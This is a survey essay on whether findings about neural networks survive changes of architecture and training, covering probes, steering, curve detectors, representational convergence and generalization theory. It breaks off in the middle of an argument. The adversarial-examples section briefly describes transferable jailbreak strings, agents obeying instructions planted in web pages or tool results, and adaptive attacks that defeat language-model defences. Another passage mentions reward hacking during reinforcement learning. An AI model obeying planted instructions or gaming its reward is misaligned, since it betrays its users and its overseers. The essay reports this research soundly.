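# Whether findings about neural networks survive changes of architecture and training

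## What counts as a finding that survives

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a training procedure adjusts until the network does well on examples. Engineers can learn little about why a network answers as it does by reading its weights. To understand networks better, interpretability researchers look inside trained networks for parts that correspond to something a person can name, while deep learning theorists look for mathematical laws of training and of performance on new data. Both groups study the networks that exist at the time, which have changed in kind several times since the early 2010s.

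In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network, which reads text in order and carries a running summary forward, to predict the next byte of Amazon product reviews. They gave it no sentiment labels, but one of its 4,096 internal units tracked whether a review was favourable. A threshold on that unit alone sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all the units. When the researchers held the unit at a positive or negative value, the network wrote reviews with the matching sentiment.

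Transformers, in which a mechanism called attention moves information between positions in a text, then replaced recurrent networks. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for sentiment in transformers of 85 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They found it along a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many units, rather than in any single unit. Removing that direction eliminated 76% of the above-chance accuracy on a standard set of film reviews. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, repeated the search in the newer Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, using matched positive and negative accounts of the same event. They also found a shared direction, but it typically accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference between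 the representations of two matched texts. Part of the remainder varied systematically with tone and intended reader.

Whether the 2017 finding survived depends on how we define it. The single sentiment unit is gone, but language models still learn to recognize sentiment without labels. The claim that one number captures nearly all of it now looks too strong. The same uncertainty applies to any result about a kind of network that engineers have since replaced.

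### How the networks changed

In computer vision, the dominant networks of the 2010s were convolutional networks, in which each layer applies the same small filters at every place in the image. This design assumes that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) instead cut images into patches and fed them to a nearly standard transformer, which can combine information from any two patches from the first layer onward and has to learn spatial relations from data. After training on the mid-sized ImageNet collection, the transformer was a few percentage points less accurate than comparable convolutional networks. After training on 14 million to 300 million images, it approached or beat the best convolutional networks.

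Large models keep the basic transformer design of small ones but differ in width, number of layers and amount of training data. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, point out that many interpretability studies used only toy or small language models, and that the value of these studies for large models depends on whether the same structures recur there.

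A pretrained model, also called a base model, has learned only to predict text. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it further on human demonstrations and on human judgments of which answers are better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that its InstructGPT models have the same architecture as GPT-3 and differ only in their fine-tuning, which used human data and a different objective.

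Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before the final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a model, R1-Zero, that learned to do this through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and training strengthens whatever earns reward. The reward depended on a correct final answer and a fixed format, not on the content of the reasoning. During training, responses grew longer, and accuracy on problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1-Zero started from a base model and skipped chat training, so a model does not always go through the training stages in the order the field developed them. DeepSeek also released distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the large model's outputs. They write similar chains of thought but often have had no reinforcement learning of their own, so a finding about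 distilled models may not hold for models trained with reinforcement learning, or the reverse.

Agents, finally, act through tools, often over many steps. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, set out the difference formally. In preference training for chat, an episode consists of one prompt and one response a, and training maximises the expected reward E[r(a)]. An agent observes part of its surroundings, acts, receives a result and acts again. Training then maximises

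E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜ is the action, and γ is a factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The data change as well, because tool results and other feedback from the environment accumulate in what the model reads.

### Activations, directions and probes

As a network processes an input, each layer computes a vector of numbers called its activation. A language model has one vector at each layer for each position in the text. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, for instance that a review is favourable. A circuit is a set of connected parts of the network that carry out an identifiable computation.

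Many features correspond roughly to directions in the space of activations. The simplest recipe for finding one needs two groups of inputs that differ in the property of interest, such as positive reviews (group A) and negative reviews (group B):

r = (mean activation on group A) − (mean activation on group B)

A new input with activation x receives as its score the projection of x on r:

score(x) = (x · r) / |r|

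Here x · r is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and |r| is the length of r. A high score means the input resembles group A. Besides sentiment, researchers have used the recipe for truthfulness and for refusal, which is when a chat model declines a harmful request.

A probe is a simple classifier that detects a property from activations. The score above becomes a probe once someone chooses a cutoff. Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the cutoff, so it can stay the same when the cutoff stops working. If all the scores shift upward in a new model but keep their ranking, the AUROC doesn't change, but the old cutoff can flag nearly everything.

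Steering uses a direction r to change a model's behaviour. The experimenter replaces an activation h with h + a·r/|r|, where a sets the strength, and observes what the model does. This tests whether the direction affects behaviour, which a probe cannot show because it can succeed on information that the model carries but does not use.

The two uses also favour different directions. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions of the form

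w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ r

in three chat models. Σ, the covariance within each group, measures how widely activations scatter along each axis, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ discounts the axes along which members of the same group already differ a great deal. A large λ brings w back to r. With moderate discounting, probes for truthfulness and sentiment reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for r itself. Steering worked best closer to r. For truthfulness, the best probe shifted the models' answers only 21% to 64% as much as r did at an equal disturbance of unrelated text.

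All of these recipes start from a property that the researcher has already named. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction in the dictionary, and nearly all of the f are zero for any one input. People then examine the inputs that activate a feature and try to infer what it represents.

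### A toy example

Suppose a model has two units, and its mean activation is (3, 1) on group A and (1, 1) on group B. The difference between these means is r = (2, 0), a gap of 2 along the direction (1, 0).

Developers now train the model further. The gap between the groups still has length 2, but it has rotated by 60 degrees, so the new difference of means is (2 cos 60°, 2 sin 60°), or about (1, 1.73). The groups are now only 1 apart along the old direction, but 2 apart along a direction refitted on the new model. If scores within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the old direction gives an AUROC of 0.76 and the refitted one gives 0.92. If the rotation had been 90 degrees, the old direction would have performed at chance, while the refitted one would still have given 0.92. A researcher who tried only the old direction after the 60-degree rotation would report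 that half of the gap had disappeared, even though its length had not changed.

The example assumes that both models share the same coordinates, which is reasonable when one is a further-trained copy of the other. The assumption does not hold for models from different families because, as Sadeghi and Becker explain, the activations of such models have different dimensions and bases, so researchers cannot use a direction from one model directly in the other.

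### What a retest can show

A retest checks an earlier finding in a model with a different architecture, size or training. The original measurement may work unchanged. The method may work only after someone refits it on the new model, as in the rotated example. Even after refitting, it may work less well, as it would if the gap had shrunk to 0.5, or it may fail.

The practical difference between the first two outcomes is large. A measurement that works unchanged can go straight into use. Refitting requires fresh examples of both groups, which are easy to collect for film reviews but hard to collect for a behaviour that nobody has yet observed. It can also require finding a new layer as well as computing new averages. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) report that a refusal direction in Qwen2.5-72B had no effect halfway through the network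 and full effect three quarters of the way through.

Their main experiment tested a method between reuse and refitting. The researchers took 11 chat models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and fitted a linear map from the activations of one model to those of another on unlabelled prompts. They then carried directions and probes through the map. Sentiment probes built inside each target model with its own labels averaged 89.5% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Probes carried through a map fitted on ordinary questions reached 81.7%. Adding 256 unlabelled reviews to the fitting data raised this to 89.6%, while a map fitted only on school mathematics problems gave 57.5%. The models were the same each time, so a poor result in a retest can come from the map between the two models, and earlier reports of failed transfer may partly reflect this.

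For their other tools, Armstrong and colleagues reported recovery:

recovery = (effect of carried tool − effect of no tool) / (effect of native tool − effect of no tool)

A native tool is one built in the target model itself, so 100% means that the carried tool works equally well. The ratio isn't meaningful where the native tool doesn't help. The researchers left such targets out of their averages, so average recovery can be high even when native tools fail on some targets. On ARC, a set of science questions, a direction for picking correct answers lowered Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 37% to 34%, even though it was fitted with the model's own labels. This target was among those excluded.

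A finding can also hold up for one use and weaken for another. When Sadeghi and Becker transferred directions between their three models, probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target's own probe. Steering directions kept 44% to 93% of the native effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. This evidence is only suggestive, because nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by thresholds fixed in advance, and part of the loss in steering may come from imperfect maps between the models.

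### Five kinds of finding

Findings about neural networks make different kinds of claims, so different evidence would count against them. The narrowest kind is a particular result, such as the 2017 finding that a single unit tracked sentiment. To retest it in another model, a researcher must first decide what would count as the same result. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five respects in which parts of two models might correspond: their function, the point in training at which they form, their position, their relations to other parts, and their geometry in the space of weights or activations.

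Trott tested two of these on attention heads that look mainly at the immediately preceding token (a word or piece of a word). He trained models of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine runs per size that differed only in their random seed. In all four sizes, these heads tended to form after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. The claim about timing therefore held across sizes, but a claim naming the layer could fail when only the seed changed. Trott measured only where the heads direct attention, not what they contribute to the model's predictions.

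A quantitative law gives a more definite prediction. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes several such laws. One applies to networks trained by plain gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step downhill on the error. The steepest curvature of the error surface tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the step size, and then stays near that value. Anyone can compute 2/η before training a new network, so there is nothing to refit. The law might still hold for one training procedure and not for another.

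Methods survive more easily than results, because a method survives if it keeps producing true findings, even when they differ from the old ones. The difference of means has a good record by this standard. But a method's success on models trained in one way is weak evidence that it will work on models trained in another. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports a test of four interpretability techniques on 61 models trained to have known quirks, using seven training methods and two base architectures. How well the techniques worked depended strongly on how a model had acquired its quirk, even when the quirk was equally strong. When the training methods were ranked by how interpretable the resulting models were, the ranking rarely carried over from one architecture to the other.

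Concepts such as feature, circuit and direction are even more durable, partly because they predict less. Without a fixed measure, a concept of this kind can survive almost any result. One example is universality, the hypothesis that different networks learn the same features and circuits. Simon and colleagues note that convolutional networks and transformers perform about equally well on vision tasks when computing power, data and training recipe match. Many comparisons also find similar representations inside different networks, but this apparent convergence depends heavily on the chosen measure of similarity.

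A known failure mode is useful in a different way, because engineers can guard against it before they understand the new system. One example is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better at what the score is meant to measure. DeepSeek's researchers had observed that learned reward models, which are networks that grade answers, are susceptible to it in large-scale reinforcement learning. They therefore graded the reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1* with fixed rules, such as running code against test cases. They needed a learned reward for general helpfulness, but used it only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps because they had found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking.

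## Convolutional networks, 2012 to 2021, and what later models kept

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) shows all 96 first-layer filters of AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. Many are striped patches, called Gabor filters, that respond to an edge or grating at one angle and spacing. Others are blobs of colour. Gabor filters turned up so regularly that *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described it as widely accepted that vision models trained on natural images learn them in the first layer.

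This finding has lasted well, partly because it depends little on the network. In 1996, Olshausen and Field obtained similar filters by optimizing only for a sparse description of natural images, without classifying anything. A vision transformer begins by multiplying each image patch by a learned matrix, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that the main components of this matrix also look like simple patterns suited to describing fine detail within a patch.

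It was less clear whether two networks would learn the same thing in deeper layers. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained several AlexNet-type networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They ran the same images through each network, correlated the activations of every unit in one with those of every unit in another, and paired the best matches. Some units had a close counterpart and others had none. Small groups of units often covered the same subspace in both networks even where the individual units did not match. For example, one network might have units for x and y while another has units for x + y and x − y, and each pair can be computed from the other.

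Later work mostly supports this. Researchers found a single unit that tracked sentiment in 2017, but transformers represent sentiment as a direction. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) found almost no matching units between a transformer and a recurrent model, although many of the two models' sparse-autoencoder features matched.

### Curve detectors and how they were checked

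*Zoom In* made three claims. The first is that features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study and understand. The third, the universality hypothesis, is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. Olah and colleagues called these claims speculative and compared them with three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the third of which turned out to be badly wrong.

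Their best-examined example came from InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. A family of units in one of its early layers responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each unit responds most strongly to a different orientation. The researchers offered seven arguments that these units detect curves. Images optimised to excite a unit showed curves. Photographs that strongly excited it contained curves at the expected angle, and drawn curves also excited it. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one unit gradually stopped firing as its neighbour in the family started. The other three arguments concerned how earlier units build the curve detectors, how later units use them, and whether a person could write an equivalent circuit by hand.

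The main inputs to a curve detector are line detectors and smaller, earlier curve detectors. A 5×5 grid of weights connects each earlier detector to each later one, with one weight per relative position. If the two prefer the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form a curve. At each point along its preferred arc, the later detector therefore responds to a small curve tangent to the arc. Earlier detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the arc and suppress the response. The pattern of weights rotates with the preferred orientation.

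In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues examined one of these units more closely. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the unit had responded to them. Almost all the images that produced strong responses contained curves, but such responses were rare. Clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's average output. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and showed that many images labelled as having no curve did contain a faint one. *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes a small artificial network with weights set by hand, whose curve units approximated the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations. This is stronger evidence, because rebuilding a behaviour tests an explanation harder than fitting examples does, although Olah and colleagues noted many small weights in the original network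 whose role they did not understand.

There was much less evidence for universality. Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors both appeared in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine texture on one side and a smooth area on the other, and seem to help find the edges of objects against blurred backgrounds. Both features also formed in models trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal. All four networks were convolutional, and both features are in early layers, where people already expected networks to have similar features because of earlier findings about Gabor filters.

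Many units had no single meaning. One in InceptionV1 responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues suspected that networks save space by spreading a feature over units that mainly represent other features, an arrangement they called superposition. Sparse autoencoders later gave researchers a way to test this. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that some units that had seemed uninterpretable help represent interpretable features. These features included additional curve detectors at orientations that the original family had covered poorly. This supports the claim that features are directions and weakens the case for interpreting networks one unit at a time.

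### The same features in vision transformers

Vision transformers share some of the features found in convolutional networks. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, generated images that excite individual units. They found that, as in convolutional networks, the units progress from simple patterns in early layers to whole objects in late ones, and the models use the backgrounds of images. Dravid and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, found single units that respond to the same visual patterns in convolutional networks, transformers and image generators. Some units therefore do recur, which qualifies the 2015 result, but the study does not show that most do.

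Other properties changed in transformers. In a convolutional network, each layer sees a somewhat wider area than the one before. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, found that transformers gather information from across the whole image even in their lowest layers, and that their representations change less from layer to layer. A claim that names a depth, such as "curves form in the third block", therefore has no obvious equivalent in a transformer. Ghiasi and colleagues also found that the transformers' predictions depended much less on fine, high-frequency detail than those of convolutional networks.

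*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reported a new finding, that large vision transformers use a few patches of plain background to store information about the whole image. These patches have abnormally large activations, which disappear when the model has spare positions to use instead.

Some features that seemed new in transformers had more to do with training than with architecture. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) reported units for abstract concepts in a convolutional network trained to match images with captions. One unit responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and his written name. Ghiasi and colleagues later found units for abstract concepts in transformers trained in the same way.

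None of these studies repeated the full set of curve checks on a transformer. They support a general resemblance between the two architectures, which is a weaker result than finding the same circuit in both.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Researchers can also compare two models without naming any features, by checking whether both represent the same inputs as similar. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that as networks grow, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their architecture, training objective or type of data. They argued that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and that larger models are more likely to find one that works for many.

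Their measure is called mutual nearest neighbours. For each of n items, take the k items whose activations are closest to it in model A, do the same in model B, and count the overlap:

alignment = average over items i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Here N_A(i) is the set of neighbours of item i in model A. To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to the vision model and their captions to the language model, and set k to 10. If an image and its caption share two of their ten neighbours, that item scores 0.2. Unrelated models would average about 0.01.

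Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on a wide range of tasks resembled each other more than weak ones did. Better language models also aligned more closely with vision models. However, the highest alignment score between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses the sizes of the similarities as well as the ranking of neighbours. Each model gives a table of similarities between all pairs of items, K for one model and L for the other. After centring both tables,

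CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

which is 1 when the tables are proportional. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that this score rises with model size even when there is nothing to find. With a fixed number of items, wider activations produce more chance correlation. Researchers also usually report the best match over all pairs of layers, and deeper models offer more pairs to choose from. To correct for both effects, the researchers shuffled which caption belonged to which image, repeated the whole analysis many times, and took the 95th percentile of the results as a threshold t:

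calibrated score = (observed − t) / (1 − t), or 0 if the observed score is below t

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

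*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that the local and global measures in this comparison differed in more than scale, because the local one used only the identity of neighbours while the global ones used numerical similarities. The paper introduced a global measure that finds the shortest set of links connecting all the items in each model, then counts the links the two sets share, ignoring their lengths. On this measure, too, alignment survived calibration and generally rose with model capacity. When the lengths of the shared links also had to agree, alignment weakened at both scales and the trend with capacity flattened.

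The number of items also matters. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept k at 10 and enlarged the pool of possible neighbours. Alignment between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. That is still far above chance, but the two models almost never agree on the closest matches once the pool contains close ones. For example, a picture of a car might be closest to a picture of another car in the same pose, while its caption is closest to a caption about the same make of car. Alignment between models of the same type fell much less in the larger pool. When k grew in proportion to the pool, agreement between vision and language stayed stable. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the pool, so Koepke and colleagues argue that even the "local" agreement found by Gröger and colleagues reflects broad categories.

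The predicted growth of alignment with ability has also slowed. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test with 55 language models, including recent ones. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than the newer models' average did. Leaving out chat and reasoning models did not change this, so post-training doesn't explain it. The trend partly continued on two older benchmarks that are closer to plain text prediction.

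Some similarity between networks does not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which covers language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, reports an average CKA of 0.864 between models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. Calibrating the score by shuffling the items would not remove this effect, because two untrained networks given the same texts both preserve some of the similarity between those texts. A high score after calibration rules out chance, but showing that training produced the similarity also requires an untrained baseline.

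Other tests are more favourable. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision and language models make some of the same subtle distinctions, which match human judgments. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) examined models that predict how a scene will change. For several pairs of good models, a simple map from one model's activations to the other's preserved the ability to plan, although differences in architecture limited the effect.

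The strongest support comes from an experiment that changed models' behaviour. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, computed for each word the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. Across 23 language models from five families, the similarity (CKA) between models' sets of directions rose from 0.50 in the first layers to 0.78 in late ones. Shuffling the words reduced it to 0.002. Similarity also grew with model size, but levelled off above about 1 billion parameters. They then fitted a rotation between two models on some words and used it to transfer the directions for others. The transferred directions had 92% of the steering effect achieved with an unrestricted linear map. The method also worked between language models and image classifiers trained without text. Transferring an object's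 direction from a language model into a classifier raised that object's score above almost all others.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Steering a classifier towards "elephant" requires agreement about categories, which Koepke and colleagues also found. The tests do not support agreement between vision and language on fine detail. Comparisons between models of the same type are more relevant to someone who wants to carry findings from one language model to the next, and they show much higher agreement. When Koepke and colleagues gave six language models captions of images from a single category, the models' rankings of which captions were most alike correlated at 0.94 to 0.98.

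### Adversarial examples

Networks also share weaknesses. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, reported that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make a classifier misclassify it. These altered images, called adversarial examples, often caused errors in other networks too, including some with a different design or different training images.

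Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed adversarial examples to local linearity, meaning that over small distances a network's output behaves much like a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose a unit adds up 150,000 pixel values with weights of size 0.01, and every pixel changes by 0.01. If the changes are random, most of them cancel and the sum typically moves by about 0.04. If they all move the sum in the same direction, it moves by 15. On this account, networks are vulnerable because they have many inputs, and adversarial examples transfer between networks because those trained on the same task learn similar weights.

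Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Images contain patterns, which they called non-robust features, that predict the label well but that people cannot see and tiny changes can reverse. To test this, they altered images so that a classifier mistook them for another class, then labelled them with that wrong class. To people, the training set looked mislabelled. A new network trained only on these images still classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes. The invisible patterns must therefore carry information about the classes.

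The two explanations are partly compatible, since one concerns how small changes add up and the other concerns what they change. The second explanation does not cover every case. In a published reply, *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer between networks, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful about the true classes.

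Non-robust features complicate universality because the features that networks share may be patterns no person would think to look for. Features that people understand can also be fragile. Cammarata and colleagues found that barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift a curve detector's response by several standard deviations, and they saw similar fragility in the early Gabor units.

In language models, the failure persists but the explanations fit less well. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed that strings of text optimised on open models could also make closed commercial models comply with harmful requests. Text can only change by whole tokens, so it has no equivalent of an invisible change to every pixel, and the argument from local linearity does not carry over directly. That argument still applies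 to models that accept images, but attacks transfer less reliably between them. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 40 such models and found that images optimised to defeat one model's safeguards rarely worked on others. The idea of non-robust features still applies loosely, since a model may rely on cues that worked in training but that its developers did not intend.

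Agents also have a weakness that does not depend on either explanation. A web page or tool result can contain instructions in ordinary language, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user, because the model fails to separate the material it is working on from the commands it should obey. The text does not have to be imperceptible or strange.

The lesson that defences should be tested against attacks adapted to them has carried over more directly. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine recently published defences for image classifiers and broke six completely and one partly. Seven years later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of these defences had been reported to hold attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each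 defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

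## Theories of generalization that failed on deep networks, 2016 to 2019

Theorists tried to explain why convolutional networks also work on images outside the training set. Statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical account of learning from examples, had an explanation for older, simpler methods. Between 2016 and 2019, several experiments and one theorem showed that this explanation does not extend to deep networks.

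### Generalization bounds

A classifier's training error is the share of training examples that it gets wrong, and its true error is the chance that it gets a new example wrong. A generalization bound is a theorem that limits the gap between the two:

true error ≤ training error + penalty

The bound holds with high probability if the training examples and the new ones come independently from the same distribution, which can be unknown.

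The penalty is there because training involves choosing. Suppose someone fixes a single classifier before looking at the data. Its error on m examples then works like an opinion poll, and the chance that it understates the true error by more than ε is at most e^(−2mε²). Training instead picks a classifier because it did well on the examples, and among many candidates one may do well by luck. With N candidates, the chance that at least one is misleading by more than ε is at most N times as large. If we set this chance to δ and solve for ε, we get

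penalty = √( (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

With 50,000 examples, 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.01. A classifier with a training error of 5% then has a true error of at most 6%, with 95% confidence.

The same formula is useless for a deep network. A network with 1.65 million weights, each stored as a 32-bit number, has about 2 to the power of 53 million possible settings. The penalty for 50,000 examples is then about 19, but an error rate can never exceed 1, so theorists call the bound vacuous. Bringing the penalty below 1 would require describing the network in fewer than about 144,000 bits, or less than a tenth of a bit per weight.

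Counting settings is crude because many of them give the same classifier, so theorists prefer to measure how flexible a class of classifiers is. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way using two labels. For straight lines in a plane it is 3, since lines can split some sets of three points in every possible way but no set of four. The penalty is then roughly √(VC dimension / m), where m is the number of examples, so the bound is useful only when the VC dimension is far below m. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that a class has a guarantee of this kind for every possible data source exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

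Rademacher complexity measures flexibility on the actual training inputs. Give each input xᵢ a random label σᵢ of +1 or −1, find the classifier h that agrees best with these labels, and average over many random labellings:

complexity = average over σ of [ max over h of (1/m) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

The result is 1 if the class can fit any labels at all, and near 0 if no classifier does much better than chance.

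### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues in effect tested this on real networks in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced the label of every training image with a random one and trained standard networks without changing the training settings. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, they used two fully connected networks and small versions of Inception and AlexNet. The table gives their results without regularization (the usual measures against overfitting).

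| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1.21 million | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

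The networks memorized the random labels almost perfectly and naturally did no better than guessing on new images. According to the essay *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, they took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long to converge on random labels as on true ones.

In separate experiments, the researchers also shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, shuffled each image differently, or replaced the images with random noise. The networks still fitted the training data. They began to converge sooner on noise images than on real images with random labels, perhaps because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of the same kind of object do. When only some of the labels were random, the networks fitted every label and still learned from the correct ones, but test accuracy fell steadily as the share of random labels grew.

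ImageNet was a harder test, with 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes. Inception V3, a larger network, reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels with its settings unchanged. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, about the same as guessing.

These results rule out explanations of generalization that depend only on a network's architecture, size and training procedure. The small Inception network had the same architecture, size and training procedure in both runs, so any measure based only on these has the same value for true and random labels. With random labels, the gap between training and test accuracy was about 90 percentage points. A valid bound based on such a measure must therefore allow a gap that large with true labels too, where the actual gap was 14 points. VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, which is close to its maximum of 1, both fail in this way. So does uniform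 stability, which measures how much replacing a single training example can change the trained network, whatever the labels are.

Ordinary training reached solutions that memorized the random labels. This also counts against one possible reply, that training only ever reaches a small and simple set of classifiers even though a network could in principle represent almost anything.

Another theory was that networks generalize because regularization keeps them simple. Zhang and colleagues found that regularization helped but was not essential. On ImageNet with true labels, turning off all the regularizers they studied lowered test accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, which was far above guessing. When the labels were random, Inception V3 still fitted 91.18% of them with dropout and weight decay on. On CIFAR-10, however, AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on random labels.

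None of this contradicts the classical theorems, but they no longer explained why the networks people used worked. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that a simple class is necessary for a guarantee that covers every possible data source, but not for doing well on one particular source. Networks that memorized their labels also learned something about their inputs. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training on random labels can help a network learn a later task, although it hurts under some conditions.

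### Uniform convergence

The random-label experiments did not rule out bounds that depend on the trained network itself. Several groups replaced the parameter count with quantities such as the size of the weights, their distance from their starting values, and the margin, which is how far the correct class's score exceeds the next highest. As the essay *the other paper that killed deep learning theory* explains, networks trained on true labels tend to have smaller weights and larger margins than those trained on random labels, so these bounds could at least distinguish the two cases.

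Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked whether such bounds improve with more data, as real networks do. They trained a five-layer network on m handwritten digits, for several values of m, updating the weights after each example until the network classified 99% of the digits correctly by a fixed margin. Test error fell in proportion to m^(−0.43), but the weights moved further from their starting values as m grew, and the bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68. With ten times as much data, test error fell by about 63% while the bounds became at least 4.8 times as large. The bounds behaved better when each update used a larger batch, but a good explanation of generalization should not depend on batch size.

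They then argued that the problem lies in uniform convergence, the technique behind nearly all of these bounds. A uniform convergence bound limits the gap for every classifier in a class at once, so it covers whichever one training produces.

Their main counterexample is a simple linear classifier. Each input has a few coordinates that carry a weak but reliable signal of the class, and D further coordinates of pure noise, where D is much larger than the number of examples. After one pass of gradient descent, the weights are the sum of all the training inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. At the scales that Nagarajan and Kolter chose, the score in favour of the correct class is roughly:

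- on a training example, 4 from the signal + 32 from the noise = 36
- on a new example, 4 from the signal + 0 from the noise = 4
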